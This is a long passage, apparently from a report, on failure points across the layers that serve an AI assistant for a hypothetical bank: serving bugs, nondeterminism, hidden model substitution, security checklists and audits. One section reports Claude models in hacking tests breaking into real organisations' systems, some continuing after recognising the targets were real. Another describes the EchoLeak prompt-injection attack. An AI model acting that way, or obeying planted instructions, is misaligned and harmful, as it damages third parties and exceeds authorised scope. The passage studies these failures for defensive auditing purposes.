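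Virtual machines also fail. *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (The Hacker News, October 2026) reported a critical flaw that let a virtual machine read the memory of its host computer. Its discoverers demonstrated this in the live sandboxes of Vercel, a cloud-hosting company, but ran code on the host only in laboratory tests. Flaws in the host's kernel also weaken the assumption that the container and the virtual machine fail independently. If one kernel flaw with a probability of 1% breaches both, the chance of losing both is at least 1%, five times the earlier figure.

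When many organisations share a layer, more people examine it and one correction can serve everyone, but one flaw can also expose everyone. For example, if ten banks each wrote their own serving software, with a 10% chance per year of a serious breach, an average of one bank would be breached each year. The chance of all ten being breached in the same year would be one in ten billion if the breaches were independent. If the banks instead shared a better program, with a 2% chance per year of a flaw that led to a breach at all ten, the average would fall to 0.2 banks a year, but the chance of all ten being breached together would rise to 2%. Each bank would be safer, but a regulator concerned about the whole banking system may prefer that they use separate software.

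GPUs are already close to the second arrangement. Lin, Qu and Saileshwar put Nvidia's market share at almost 90%, and Nvidia also supplies the drivers, the container toolkit and some of the serving software. OSG (2026) noted that Nvidia's May 2026 updates covered the display drivers and two serving products, Triton and TensorRT-LLM, together. A single supplier makes it easier to find out about fixes, but a bank that wants to avoid depending on Nvidia's software would also have to change its hardware.

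Wide use doesn't guarantee that people have examined every part of a layer, either. Linux is among the most closely examined software in the world, but Cybernews reports that an AI system from the security company XBOW found a flaw in kernel code written for IBM mainframes, which few people had studied while it ran only on those machines. Newer kernels had added a virtual device that made this code reachable on ordinary computers, where a user with certain network privileges could exploit the flaw to gain root access. Developers patched the flaw, CVE-2026-72018 (severity 7.8), in July 2026.

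## How faults pass between layers, and who can find and correct them

A bank could test every layer of its assistant, find nothing wrong and still have an assistant that fails. In a well-known precedent from aviation, two Boeing 737 MAX 8 aircraft crashed shortly after take-off in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) names two failures of integration among the main causes. Boeing had updated the control software without adequately reviewing how it fitted into the aircraft, and the pilots had not been trained to counter the resulting errors. Checking the pilots' general competence would not have shown whether they could cope with that software.

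### Ten layers at 99%

The layers from chip to application number nine, and the network that connects them makes ten. Suppose each has a 0.99 chance of being free of serious faults, and suppose that the faults are independent. The chance that all ten are intact is

$$0.99^{10} \approx 0.904.$$

Ten parts that each look nearly perfect therefore make a system with almost one chance in ten of a fault somewhere.

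Shared suppliers and shared code can raise or lower this figure. If all ten layers always fail together, as they might when they share copied code, the chance that everything works rises to 0.99. If no two layers ever fail together, it falls to $1 - 10 \times 0.01 = 0.90$. A supplier could push the figure toward 0.90 by moving its best engineers from one layer to another, so that one improves as the other gets worse. No pattern of dependence can take the figure outside this range, so 0.904 is close to the worst case.

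Dependence between layers matters much more when one layer is supposed to catch another's mistakes, as with a container and the virtual machine around it. This also applies to a guard that runs on the same server as the model, because one fault there can both cause a bad reply and stop the guard from catching it.

The calculation's weakest assumption is that ten intact layers make an intact system, because layers can also fail to fit together. If each of the nine joins between neighbouring layers has its own 0.99 chance of being sound, the chance that the whole system is intact falls to $0.99^{19} \approx 0.826$. If any two of the ten layers can conflict, there are 45 pairs instead of nine, and the chance falls to $0.99^{55} \approx 0.575$. Nobody has measured these probabilities for a real system, but the arithmetic shows how testing each layer on its own could miss most of the risk.

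### When the answers change but the model doesn't

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes in unusual detail three faults in the software that serves its Claude models. The faults made some of Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Nvidia, Google and Amazon, and customers reach it through Anthropic's own service or through Google's or Amazon's.

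From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of requests to Anthropic's model Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. These were short requests, and the servers were being prepared for very long ones. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread requests among servers, and the share rose to 16% in the worst hour. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server, so some users had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing.

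From 25 August, a wrong setting on the servers that used Google's chips occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. A few people who asked a question in English got an answer with a Thai word in the middle.

The events behind the remaining fault began in December 2024, when engineers noticed that the software on Google's chips sometimes dropped the most probable token. Two steps of the calculation rounded numbers differently, one to 16 bits and the other to 32, so they could rank different tokens as the most probable. The engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they corrected the rounding and removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had also masked a fault in another routine, a fast approximate search for the most probable tokens, which sometimes returned completely wrong results. These errors depended on how many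 requests the server was processing together, which operations ran before and after the search, and whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools.

Each repair was reasonable on its own, but the second exposed a fault that the first had hidden. In the bank's assistant, the missing token could be the "not" in "you are not owed a refund", even though neither the bank nor the people who trained the model had changed anything.

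Users began to complain in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late in the month. Its routine tests had not shown the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. The faults also produced different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other.

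Anthropic corrected the wrong setting on 2 September and withdrew the faulty search from two models on 4 and 12 September. It also withdrew the search from Sonnet 4, although its engineers could not reproduce the fault there. The routing correction reached Amazon's customers by 18 September, a day after Anthropic marked the incident as resolved on its public status page, *Model output quality* (2025).

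Anthropic says that it never lowers quality to cope with demand and that these bugs alone caused the problems. That may well be true, but a customer who sees only the answers cannot confirm it.

### Identical questions, different answers

Even a server without faults can give different answers to the same question. Much of this variation comes from choosing tokens at random, which an operator can switch off by always taking the most probable token. Even then, the same input often gives different outputs, although in theory it should always give the same one.

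In September 2025, Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported a test that put the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman to the model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times, with random sampling switched off. The model gave 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 went on to give his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

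The cause is rounding. A computer keeps only a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions:

$$(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20} = 0, \qquad 0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20}) = 0.1.$$

A server processes several users' requests in a batch, and the fastest order of additions depends on the size of the batch. Other customers' traffic can therefore alter the last digits of the bank's calculation. Occasionally this changes which token ranks highest, and the two texts diverge from that token on.

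Each routine on its own always gives the same result for the same batch. Results vary only when someone runs the routines on unpredictable traffic.

The variation is harmless in the Feynman example because both answers are true, but it is more of a problem for a bank that wants to know why its assistant made a false refund. If the bank reruns the same email and gets a correct reply, it can't tell whether it has fixed the fault or the email was just processed in a different batch.

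Thinking Machines wrote replacement routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the repeatable version took 42 seconds instead of 26, although the researchers had done little to optimise it. A bank that runs its own model can decide whether repeatability is worth the money, but one that rents a model has to take what the host offers.

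### A cheaper model under the same name

A host can also change the model on purpose. It might quantise the weights, storing them with fewer bits, which saves memory and often makes the model faster. A model with 70 billion parameters needs about 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 70 at 8 bits. The host might also serve a smaller model and keep charging for the large one.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether a customer could detect model substitution. They made the substitutions themselves, so their results measure how hard substitution is to detect, not how often it happens.

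Classifiers trained to distinguish texts by four full-precision models from texts by 8-bit versions of the same models were right between 48.7% and 51.7% of the time, no better than chance. In earlier work by other researchers, the same kind of classifier had told different models apart about 98% of the time, and large from small models of one series about 80% of the time. Asking the models to identify themselves didn't help either. They usually gave the right family name, but they gave the correct size or precision less than 5% of the time, and a hidden instruction to claim to be Llama often defeated the check.

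Cai and colleagues also tried a statistical test that compares a host's answers with those from a trusted copy. For a smaller model, it detected the 8-bit version less than 20% of the time, often hardly above the 5% rate at which it would wrongly flag an honest host. It did better with a larger model, but a host can weaken the test by sending only some requests to the substitute. A dishonest host might also recognise the auditor's questions and answer those with the genuine model. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) therefore lists resistance to such tricks as a requirement for a useful test, along with accuracy and a small number of queries.

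If nobody can tell the two versions apart, the swap probably doesn't matter for most letters to customers. But the bank worries about rare failures, and classifiers trained on ordinary conversation reveal little about those. Even if the bank tested its assistant on hostile emails with the full-precision model, it has no evidence that the compressed model resists the same emails.

Token probabilities give stronger evidence than the text alone, but four of the eleven providers that Cai and colleagues compared in March 2025 did not disclose them. Rounding also makes an honest server's probabilities vary with its load, so an auditor must allow a margin of error, and slight compression of the model could go undetected within that margin.

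Another approach is to make the host prove that it ran the right calculation. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes a scheme in which the auditor poses as an ordinary user and only the host sees the weights. It assumes that a dishonest host cheats on at least 10% of requests. If the auditor could judge each checked request with certainty, 44 random checks would catch such a host 99% of the time. They would catch a host that cheats on 1% of requests only about 36% of the time. The 10% assumption is sensible for a host that wants to save money, since cheating on 1% of requests saves very little, but it doesn't cover a host that wants to treat one customer differently.

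Downloadable weights make auditing easier because anyone can run a reference copy and compare it with the hosted model. If the weights are secret, only the developer has the original. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (2026) notes that outside auditors typically see only a fixed user interface and must check afterwards, with no control over the prompts, token selection or the host's logs. Some processors can certify which software they run. Cai and colleagues consider this a promising solution, but it works only if hosts adopt it.

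### Tests that reached real organisations

These faults changed what a model wrote. When a model can act, a fault in the layers around it can do more damage.

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations during tests of their hacking ability. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that each model had to break into fictional computers and find a hidden piece of information. The prompt described the environment as a simulation without internet access. But a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environment, had left the internet connection open without either company knowing.

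Opus 4.7 gained access to a database with several hundred rows of one organisation's live data. Mythos 5's attack reached 15 real systems, including one belonging to a security company. An internal research model broke into an application belonging to the third organisation.

The earliest incidents dated from April. Anthropic began looking for them on 23 July, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Within two days Anthropic had found all three incidents among 141,006 test runs. The two organisations it managed to reach had not noticed them.

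Only six of the 141,006 runs were involved. A reviewer who read 368 transcripts chosen at random would have had about a 98% chance of missing all six.

Most of the arrangements would have been safe if the connection had been closed. Anthropic had switched off the usual safeguards to measure what the models themselves could do, and it acknowledges that this is safe only if the test is properly sealed off. The prompt, too, was accurate only if the test was sealed off. Neither company watched the tests closely enough to notice the problem at the time. The missing safeguards, the prompt and the light supervision all relied on the network being sealed, so when that failed, nothing else was in place to stop the models.

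The outcome also depended on the range of actions the models could take. If a bank accidentally connected its loan classifier to the internet, the classifier would still only answer "approve" or "refuse". A test copy of the customer-service assistant is more dangerous. If programmers told it that all the customers were fictional and lifted the refund limits, but forgot to disconnect the live payment system, it could pay out real money while following its instructions perfectly.

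Anthropic considers the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend. The evidence only partly supports this. In all four of its runs, Opus 4.7 eventually recognised that its target was real and carried on. Mythos 5 reasoned early in its run that the attack would be unacceptable on the real internet, but then reasoned its way back to believing it was in a simulation. Anthropic concedes that Mythos 5's conduct fell short. The research model stopped once it concluded that its target was real, but it had already broken in. A closed connection would have prevented all three incidents, though better judgement by the models would also have prevented or shortened at least some of them.

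Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, which makes tests less reliable because a model may behave better when it detects one. The incidents complicate this trend because the models mistook real systems for part of a test.

Nearly all of this comes from Anthropic itself. Reuters' *Anthropic says Claude AI hacked three companies during cyber tests* (2026) and PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) relied on its announcement. Anthropic said it was discussing an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems.

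### What integration audits examine

Since the 1960s, aircraft makers have used audits of how parts work together. Davis and colleagues looked for similar audits of AI. In November 2024 they searched six databases and added documents from their own collection, for a total of 4,259. Reviewers screened these for audits that cover connections beyond the model, and kept 58 documents.

The audits examine three kinds of connection, which the bank's assistant can illustrate:

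- connections between the components of one system, such as whether the records search passes amounts to the model in the right currency;
- connections between a system and its surroundings, such as whether staff notice and correct a bad reply;
- connections between AI systems, such as how a change to the hosted model affects the bank's assistant.

The third kind matters most for general-purpose systems, but the literature covers it worst. Audits usually examine either the developer's model or the finished application. Davis and colleagues found that developers and the companies that build on their models rarely worked together to trace a risk from the model through to the application. Only about a quarter of the audits discussed explicit involvement by suppliers. The bank could therefore commission an audit of its assistant, and Anthropic could test its servers, without anyone checking whether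 a routing error on those servers leads to false refunds.

Most of the literature is also still theoretical. Almost two thirds of the 58 documents propose or describe an auditing method instead of applying an existing one. Only 29.3% of the documents cover general-purpose, generative or multimodal systems. Some supposed system audits measure only the accuracy of the model. Few audits have an independent auditor, and in many the auditors work for the organisation they are auditing.

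The documents seldom assess qualities specific to integration. Compatibility (whether connected parts work together properly) is assessed in 10.3% of them, completeness (whether anything necessary is missing) in 8.6%, and whether it is clear who has the authority to decide in 6.9%. By comparison, 69% assess technical performance.

The review covers only documents in English, relies mainly on academic databases and may miss what companies do privately. Its searches also ended before most of the agents now in use existed. A newer review might find more work on general-purpose systems, but better methods wouldn't be enough, because an auditor who wants to follow a fault from the server to the refund needs access to both, and no single organisation can grant it.

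### Who can inspect, change, roll back or switch off each layer

The table shows who controls what in two versions of the bank's assistant. In the hosted version, the developer or a cloud company runs the model. In the downloaded version, the bank runs a copy of published weights on its own machines. Rolling back means returning to an earlier version.

| Layer | Version | Who can inspect it | Who can change it | Who can roll it back | Who can switch it off |
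|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip, memory and firmware | Hosted | Supplier; host in part | Supplier writes updates, host installs them | Host, if the supplier permits it | Host |
| | Downloaded | Supplier; bank in part | Supplier writes updates, bank installs them | Bank, if the supplier permits it | Bank |
| Drivers, containers, network and serving software | Hosted | Host | Host | Host | Host |
| | Downloaded | Bank, where suppliers publish the code | Bank | Bank | Bank |
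| Weights file and model | Hosted | Developer, and any host with access to the weights | Developer | Developer or host | Developer or host, for everyone they serve |
| | Downloaded | Anyone with a copy | Anyone, for their own copy | Anyone who kept the old file | Each holder, for their own copy |
| Stored instructions and documents | Both | Bank | Bank; for documents, also customers and strangers | Bank, if it kept earlier versions | Bank |
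| Outside tools | Both | Supplier; bank if the code is public | Supplier | Supplier, or bank if it runs its own copy | Supplier; bank can disconnect them |
| Application | Both | Bank | Bank | Bank | Bank |

Many arrangements fall between the two. For instance, a bank can pay a cloud company to run a model with published weights. The company controls the servers, but the bank can keep its own copy for comparison.

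With a hosted model, the people who can notice a fault often can't correct it. The bank sees strange replies but can't inspect the servers, while the host may not read the replies and wouldn't necessarily know that a refund was wrong if it did. In August 2025, it took weeks of complaints to connect bad replies to their causes on Anthropic's servers. Once Anthropic had found those causes, though, it could correct the servers for all the customers who used them, without asking customers to install anything.

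The host can also stop the model for customers who want to keep using it. Davis and colleagues describe Belo, an Argentine financial technology company that lost its access to Claude without warning. The loss disrupted more than 60 accounts, and Belo could object only through an online form. A bank in that position would need a second supplier or enough staff to answer the emails. Which company is responsible for the consequences is a legal question, but a contract can at least require the host to give notice before it changes or withdraws the model.

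Downloading the weights gives the bank much more control over its own assistant. It can keep one exact version for years, choose the precision itself, pay for repeatable answers and let an auditor examine every layer it runs. But the bank also takes on the host's work. When Nvidia publishes new flaws, the bank's own staff have to install the fixes, and a small bank may do this worse than a large cloud company would.

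Across all users, however, control over published weights is much weaker. The developer can remove the file from its website, but this doesn't delete existing copies, which run without any connection to the developer. Some programs connect to their maker's servers for updates or permission to run. A file of numbers can't do this by itself, and whoever runs it chooses the software around it. Safetensors files can't contain executable code, which makes them safe to open but also prevents the developer from building in an off switch.

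Suppose researchers discovered a backdoor in a widely used set of published weights. The developer could announce the problem and offer a corrected version, and large hosts could stop serving the old one. That would protect most of the careful users. But the developer wouldn't have a complete list of who has a copy, and anyone who wanted the old behaviour could keep it. They could also train the model further to weaken its refusals, and pass on the result. A licence may forbid this, but it doesn't stop anyone willing to break it. Developers therefore have to find the most serious mistakes before they publish the weights, whereas they can still correct a hosted model after release.

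## What checklists can and cannot cover

Nobody can test the bank's assistant on every email, and the bank can't inspect its host's servers. A checklist is meant to help it at least avoid repeating mistakes that others have already made. Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) explain in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* that safety engineers assume people overlook things, and that going through a list of known sources of risk makes such oversights much less likely.

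### How an incident becomes a question

People make checklists by collecting known failures, grouping those with a common cause, and turning each group into a question or a required measure. For example, *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) describes a variant of EchoLeak, an attack on Microsoft's assistant Copilot, in which an attacker emails a company a hidden instruction. When an employee later asks Copilot to summarise the thread, Copilot sends earlier messages and attachments to the attacker. OWASP, a non-profit organisation that publishes lists of common security risks, grouped this with other attacks in which planted text changes an agent's goal, under the name "Agent Goal Hijack". The recommended measures include strict limits on what each tool can do, which the bank could turn into the question "Can the assistant send email to anyone other than the customer who wrote?"

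The bank can answer this question without knowing anything about EchoLeak, but the danger may remain even if the answer is reassuring. The stranger who wanted a false refund had opened an account, so he was a customer. An assistant that replies only to him could still include another customer's details.

A list also depends on which failures its makers know about. In *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025) say of the ten entries in OWASP's list for agents that "these are not theoretical risks", but they name a specific incident for only six. For "Cascading Failures", Sotiropoulos describes a false alarm that makes one security agent after another shut systems down, but names no organisation where this happened. Listing such a risk before it causes an accident is sensible, but there is less evidence for it than for EchoLeak.

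The ranking in OWASP's other list, for applications built on language models, depends heavily on the evidence used. It comes mainly from a vote among security experts, but for the 2026 edition OWASP also analysed 7,714 recorded incidents, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). The experts put prompt injection first. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten if ranked by number of incidents alone. OWASP's explanation is that security teams work hard to stop it, so fewer successful attacks reach a public database.

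That explanation is plausible, but victims may not be noticing the attacks. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a warning from a May 2026 workshop that ordinary security monitoring may not capture prompt injection. The experts may also have overrated the risk. The incident count doesn't show which explanation is right, and attack tests show that prompt injection works but not how often criminals use it.

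By contrast, misinformation, meaning false output that people or software rely on, is among the most frequent problems in the incident data but ranks only seventh. The bank therefore shouldn't treat a list's ranking as an estimate of its own risk. A false statement about refund rules may cost it more than an attack that ranks higher.

### The main lists and their users

OWASP (2026) intends its list for language-model applications for developers, system designers and security staff. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* gives the ten entries in order:

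1. prompt injection
2. sensitive information disclosure
3. excessive agency
4. supply chain risks
5. data and model poisoning
6. unbounded consumption
7. misinformation
8. hidden context exposure
9. vector and embedding weaknesses
10. improper output handling

Excessive agency means that an assistant has more tools, permissions or independence than its job requires. It rose from sixth place to third. OWASP quotes the chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, who considers it the risk for which expert judgment most clearly matches the incidents. The separate list for agents covers dangers such as false information in an agent's memory and forged messages between agents.

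The U.S. National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a broader approach in its Generative AI Profile, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Autio, Schwartz and colleagues, 2024), a voluntary guide for organisations that develop, use or evaluate AI. It covers 12 risks, including misinformation and ethical concerns as well as security, and suggests more than 200 actions, according to *NIST: Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1)*, a summary by a contributing organisation.

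NIST's later work concentrates on security. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a preliminary draft, covers protecting AI systems, using AI for defence and resisting attacks that use AI. According to the project's web page, *Cyber SI Profile*, NIST was still reviewing comments in autumn 2026. The new name follows an executive order of 29 September 2026 that told U.S. agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence".

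NIST is also writing more detailed guidance on security controls for five uses of AI, including language-model assistants and agents. It aimed to publish a first draft for public comment early in the fiscal year that began in October 2025, and said organisations could use "as many – or as few" suggestions as they liked. A year later, NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* offered only an outline for predictive AI. That outline would suit the bank's loan classifier, but NIST had produced nothing comparable for the customer-service assistant.

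Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025) at the University of California, Berkeley, wrote *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* mainly for the developers of large models. They set nine high-priority steps as a minimum, such as deciding in advance which risks are unacceptable, but warn that the profile doesn't contain everything a particular application or industry may need. The bank would use it mostly to question the developer of its model.

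Gipiškis and colleagues, of the AI Standards Lab, made a catalogue of risks and measures to manage them, which people writing standards can copy freely. It doesn't say when to use a measure, and it labels the less mature measures as experimental. The catalogue can serve as a checklist, but Gipiškis and colleagues warn that it isn't exhaustive.

| List | Items | Main users | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
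| OWASP, language-model applications (August 2026) | 10 risks | Developers and security staff | None required; suggests countermeasures |
| Sotiropoulos and colleagues, OWASP's list for agents (December 2025) | 10 risks | Builders and defenders of agents | None required; suggested measures include logs, signed component lists and attack tests |
| Autio and colleagues, NIST Generative AI Profile (July 2024) | 12 risks, over 200 actions | Organisations that develop, use or evaluate AI | None required; suggests actions |
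| Megas and colleagues, NIST Cyber AI Profile (draft, December 2025) | Security outcomes under 6 headings | Security and AI staff | None required; describes outcomes to aim for |
| Barrett and colleagues, Berkeley profile (January 2025) | 9 high-priority steps within longer guidance | Developers of large models | A record of the safeguards considered and the reasons for each choice |
| Gipiškis and colleagues, AI Standards Lab catalogue (2024) | 7 chapters of risks and measures | Standards writers, regulators, researchers and safety engineers | None required; leaves the choice of measures to the user |

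These lists are all voluntary, so a company that says it "follows" one may have done a great deal or very little. Some also serve a narrower purpose. For example, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) sets out ten practices for handling agents that exceed their instructions, mainly during training and testing.

### Ten questions for the bank's assistant

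The questions below adapt measures from these lists and from ordinary security practice.

| Question | How the bank could answer it | Type of answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Do all packages and outside tools match approved, signed versions? | Compare the installed files with a signed list | Checkable |
| 2. Has the bank installed the fixes for known flaws in the software it runs? | Compare version numbers with the suppliers' bulletins | Checkable |
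| 3. Can the assistant use only the tools and records it needs? | Read its permissions and try to exceed them | Checkable, once someone decides what it needs |
| 4. Does ordinary software check every refund before paying it? | Request a refund for a charge that the customer paid only once | Checkable |
| 5. Do limits apply to each customer's requests and to total refunds? | Try to exceed them | Checkable |
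| 6. Does the log include every tool request? | Compare it with the payment system's and other tools' own records | Checkable |
| 7. Can staff disconnect the assistant quickly? | Disconnect it and measure the time | Checkable |
| 8. Does the assistant resist hostile emails? | Attack it and decide whether the results are good enough | Judgement |
| 9. Has the bank prepared for foreseeable misuse? | Review the misuses that staff thought of and what they did about them | Judgement |
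| 10. Are the replies accurate and harmless? | Read a sample and assess the likely effect on customers | Judgement |

Even the answers that can be checked prove less than they seem to. A valid signature on a package shows that the supplier signed that file, but not that the file is safe. The attackers who infected Ultralytics, the image-recognition package, tampered with the process that built it, so a signature added at the end of that process would have been valid for the infected version too. The bank also can't check version numbers on its host's servers, so it would have to take the host's word for them.

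Similarly, even a complete log doesn't show which text led the assistant to request a refund, and rerunning the assistant on the same email may not reproduce the mistake.

Questions 8 to 10 have a different problem. The bank could make question 8 easier to answer by rewording it as "Has anyone tested the assistant on hostile emails in the past six months?" A dated report would answer that. But the answer would be yes whether someone sent three clumsy emails or professionals spent a month testing, and whether or not the attacks succeeded.

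A numerical limit would be better, such as allowing no more than one attack in 1,000 to succeed. The bank would then have to specify who attacks, how many attempts they get and in which situations, since all of these affect the result. It would also have to justify the choice of one in 1,000. Barrett and colleagues include such limits among their high-priority steps. They also recommend tracking important risks that nobody can yet measure, which helps keep those risks on the list.

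### Checking software, actions and replies

The claim that checklists cover more of the stack than of the output range isn't quite right. The ten questions seem to support it because the bank can check its packages, permissions and logs but needs judgement to assess what the assistant writes.

Refunds are outputs too, and questions 4 and 5 cover them with checkable answers. The model is a layer of the stack, but no item on the list can establish that its weights contain no backdoor. In their 2025 edition, Barrett and colleagues added the risk that removing backdoors may be intractable. A checklist works well where somebody can say in advance what a correct result looks like and compare the system with it. This is easier for most of the software in the stack than for free text, but both the stack and the output range have parts where a checklist works well and parts where it does not.

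A checklist can work even when a system has a large range of possible outputs. Question 4 covers every possible refund request, whatever email produced it, because the payment software applies the same rule each time. The bank has no such rule for deciding whether a reply is harmless. It could automatically check that any amount in a reply matches the customer's records, but not whether "You should be able to pay your rent on Friday" is good advice.

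The seven checkable answers out of ten prove little about checklists in general, because any ten questions reflect the preferences of whoever chose them. OWASP's list for language-model applications is a fairer test because somebody else chose the entries. Misinformation is the only entry mainly about whether an answer's content is true, as one would expect of a list written for security teams. NIST's Generative AI Profile covers content more widely. So checklists name the dangers in a system's replies, but they usually leave the user to decide whether a particular reply is acceptable.

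NIST may divide its future guidance in a similar way. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, the agency is considering one part on cybersecurity incidents and another on misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions, because a technically secure system can still cause harm through wrong outputs. The bank could pass every security item and its assistant could still tell thousands of customers the wrong refund deadline.

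Gipiškis and colleagues suggest that deciding which risks to accept may be the hardest step in safety engineering, because it requires moral as well as technical judgement. Engineers in older industries can often look up an accepted limit in a standard, but general-purpose AI has few such limits. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that a company's safety team and managers shouldn't set these limits alone.

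### Whether checklists reduce harm

Critics often say that checklists reward form over substance. A manager at the bank, for example, might have to complete the list before Friday's launch. Questions 8 to 10 could take weeks to answer properly, but a policy document and a short test would be enough to tick them. Colleagues may then assume that the assistant is safe and stop looking for problems. This can happen even if the manager is honest, as long as the bank rewards a complete list and nobody asks how the answers were reached.

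People who build AI systems share some of these concerns. In a 2020 study, Michael Madaio and colleagues designed a fairness checklist with 48 practitioners. They warned that people may misuse a checklist that doesn't fit the way they work. But they also found that a checklist could turn informal habits into a regular process and strengthen employees already raising concerns. At the bank, an engineer who wants to delay the launch would have a stronger case if a required item was still open. The study didn't measure whether the checklist made any AI system fairer.

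The main argument for checklists is that many attacks exploit well-known mistakes. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the U.S. Congress's audit office, describes a February 2026 attack in which a low-skilled attacker used several commercial AI services. Weak passwords and the lack of a second login step reportedly let the attacker use stolen login details to get into devices. Checklist items on passwords and login steps would have identified both weaknesses. An equally simple item would have helped the owners of the more than 2,000 servers whose GPU reports anyone on the internet could read.

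The best-known studies of whether checklists reduce harm come from surgery. In 2009, Alex Haynes and colleagues reported that deaths fell from 1.5% to 0.8% of patients after eight hospitals worldwide introduced a 19-item safety checklist. In 2014, David Urbach and colleagues studied 101 hospitals in Ontario, Canada, where the government had pressed hospitals to adopt such checklists. Deaths fell only from 0.71% to 0.65%, a difference that could easily be due to chance, although hospitals reported their staff almost always used the list.

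The Ontario result could mean that many surgical teams ticked the boxes without changing how they worked, but there are other possible explanations. Ontario's death rate was already lower than the rate the eight hospitals achieved with the checklist, which left less room for improvement. The earlier study also had no comparison group, so something other than the checklist may have caused part of its larger fall in the death rate. Together, the studies suggest that the bank shouldn't expect much from a checklist just because its staff report using it.

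The UK's Cyber Essentials scheme is closer to the bank's situation. It requires five basic protections: firewalls, secure settings, prompt updates, control over user accounts and defence against malicious software. Jose Such and colleagues at Lancaster University assessed how well these would protect several small and medium-sized companies against 200 known flaws that attackers could exploit over the internet with widely available tools. In 2019 they reported that the protections would fully or partly deal with more than 99% of the flaws. The UK government also says that organisations with these protections make 92% fewer insurance claims.

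The insurance figure probably overstates the effect, because organisations that adopt the scheme may already have been more careful. The Lancaster study avoids this problem by assessing the same networks with and without the protections, but it covers only known flaws and common tools. Both results are relevant to the bank's own computers and to much of the software beneath its assistant. They provide almost no evidence about prompt injection, which needs no unpatched software or stolen password, or about whether the assistant's replies are true.

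Evidence on AI checklists is much weaker. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, found that most existing methods for evaluating AI systems lack evidence that they are usable or effective. They proposed a more detailed method, with interview questions and a table of good practices, and tried it on two tools, one that tags business documents and one that helps a public agency allocate housing. They also interviewed six experts. The method uncovered problems specific to each tool, but two tools with well-defined jobs are a limited test for something as flexible as the bank's assistant. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't try to establish whether a better development process causes better results.

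The bank can still make a rough estimate of what a list might do for it. Suppose 90 of every 100 attacks exploit mistakes on the list, and the list's measures stop 95% of those. The number of attacks that get past these measures falls from 100 to

$$90 \times 0.05 + 10 = 14.5.$$

More than two thirds of the remaining attacks would be ones the list doesn't cover. The improvement would probably last against criminals who try the same known flaw on thousands of companies and move on when it fails. But someone determined to rob this bank would look for another way in, and can read the same public lists to see what its defenders have probably checked.

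The box-ticking criticism therefore applies least to questions 1 to 7, where another person can repeat the check and get the same answer, and most to questions 8 to 10. For those three, the bank could adopt Barrett and colleagues' recommendation to record which measures it considered and why it chose or rejected each one. The manager could still write poor reasons before Friday's launch, but a colleague or outsider could then challenge them.

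## What audits can and cannot establish

An outsider who wants to challenge the bank manager's reasons needs evidence that the manager didn't select, and an auditor's job is to collect it. In a useful audit report, the auditor also identifies which statements they tested and which they took on trust.

### From a claim to a dated finding

Suppose the bank claims that its assistant refunds a charge only if the customer has paid it twice. To make this claim precise enough to test, the auditor first has to establish whether it includes refunds that staff approved by hand and which months it covers. Based on the answers, the auditor might set a scope that includes every automatic refund since 1 June but excludes the assistant's written replies and the servers of the company that hosts the model. The report has to state both exclusions.

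The auditor and the bank then agree on access. To test this claim, the auditor needs the payment system's own records, the assistant's log, the wrapper's code and a test copy of the assistant. The auditor cannot test it if the bank supplies only a spreadsheet of refunds that its own staff prepared, because then only the spreadsheet itself can be checked.

The auditor should choose tests that fit the claim. To check the past, the auditor can see whether every refund since June matches a pair of identical charges. Requesting undeserved refunds from the test copy gives some evidence about the future. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) advises auditors to write down their questions, measures and pass marks before they see any results, so that nobody can adjust them later. The company should get a chance to correct factual errors in the draft. If it withholds material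 without a good reason, the auditor should draw an unfavourable conclusion.

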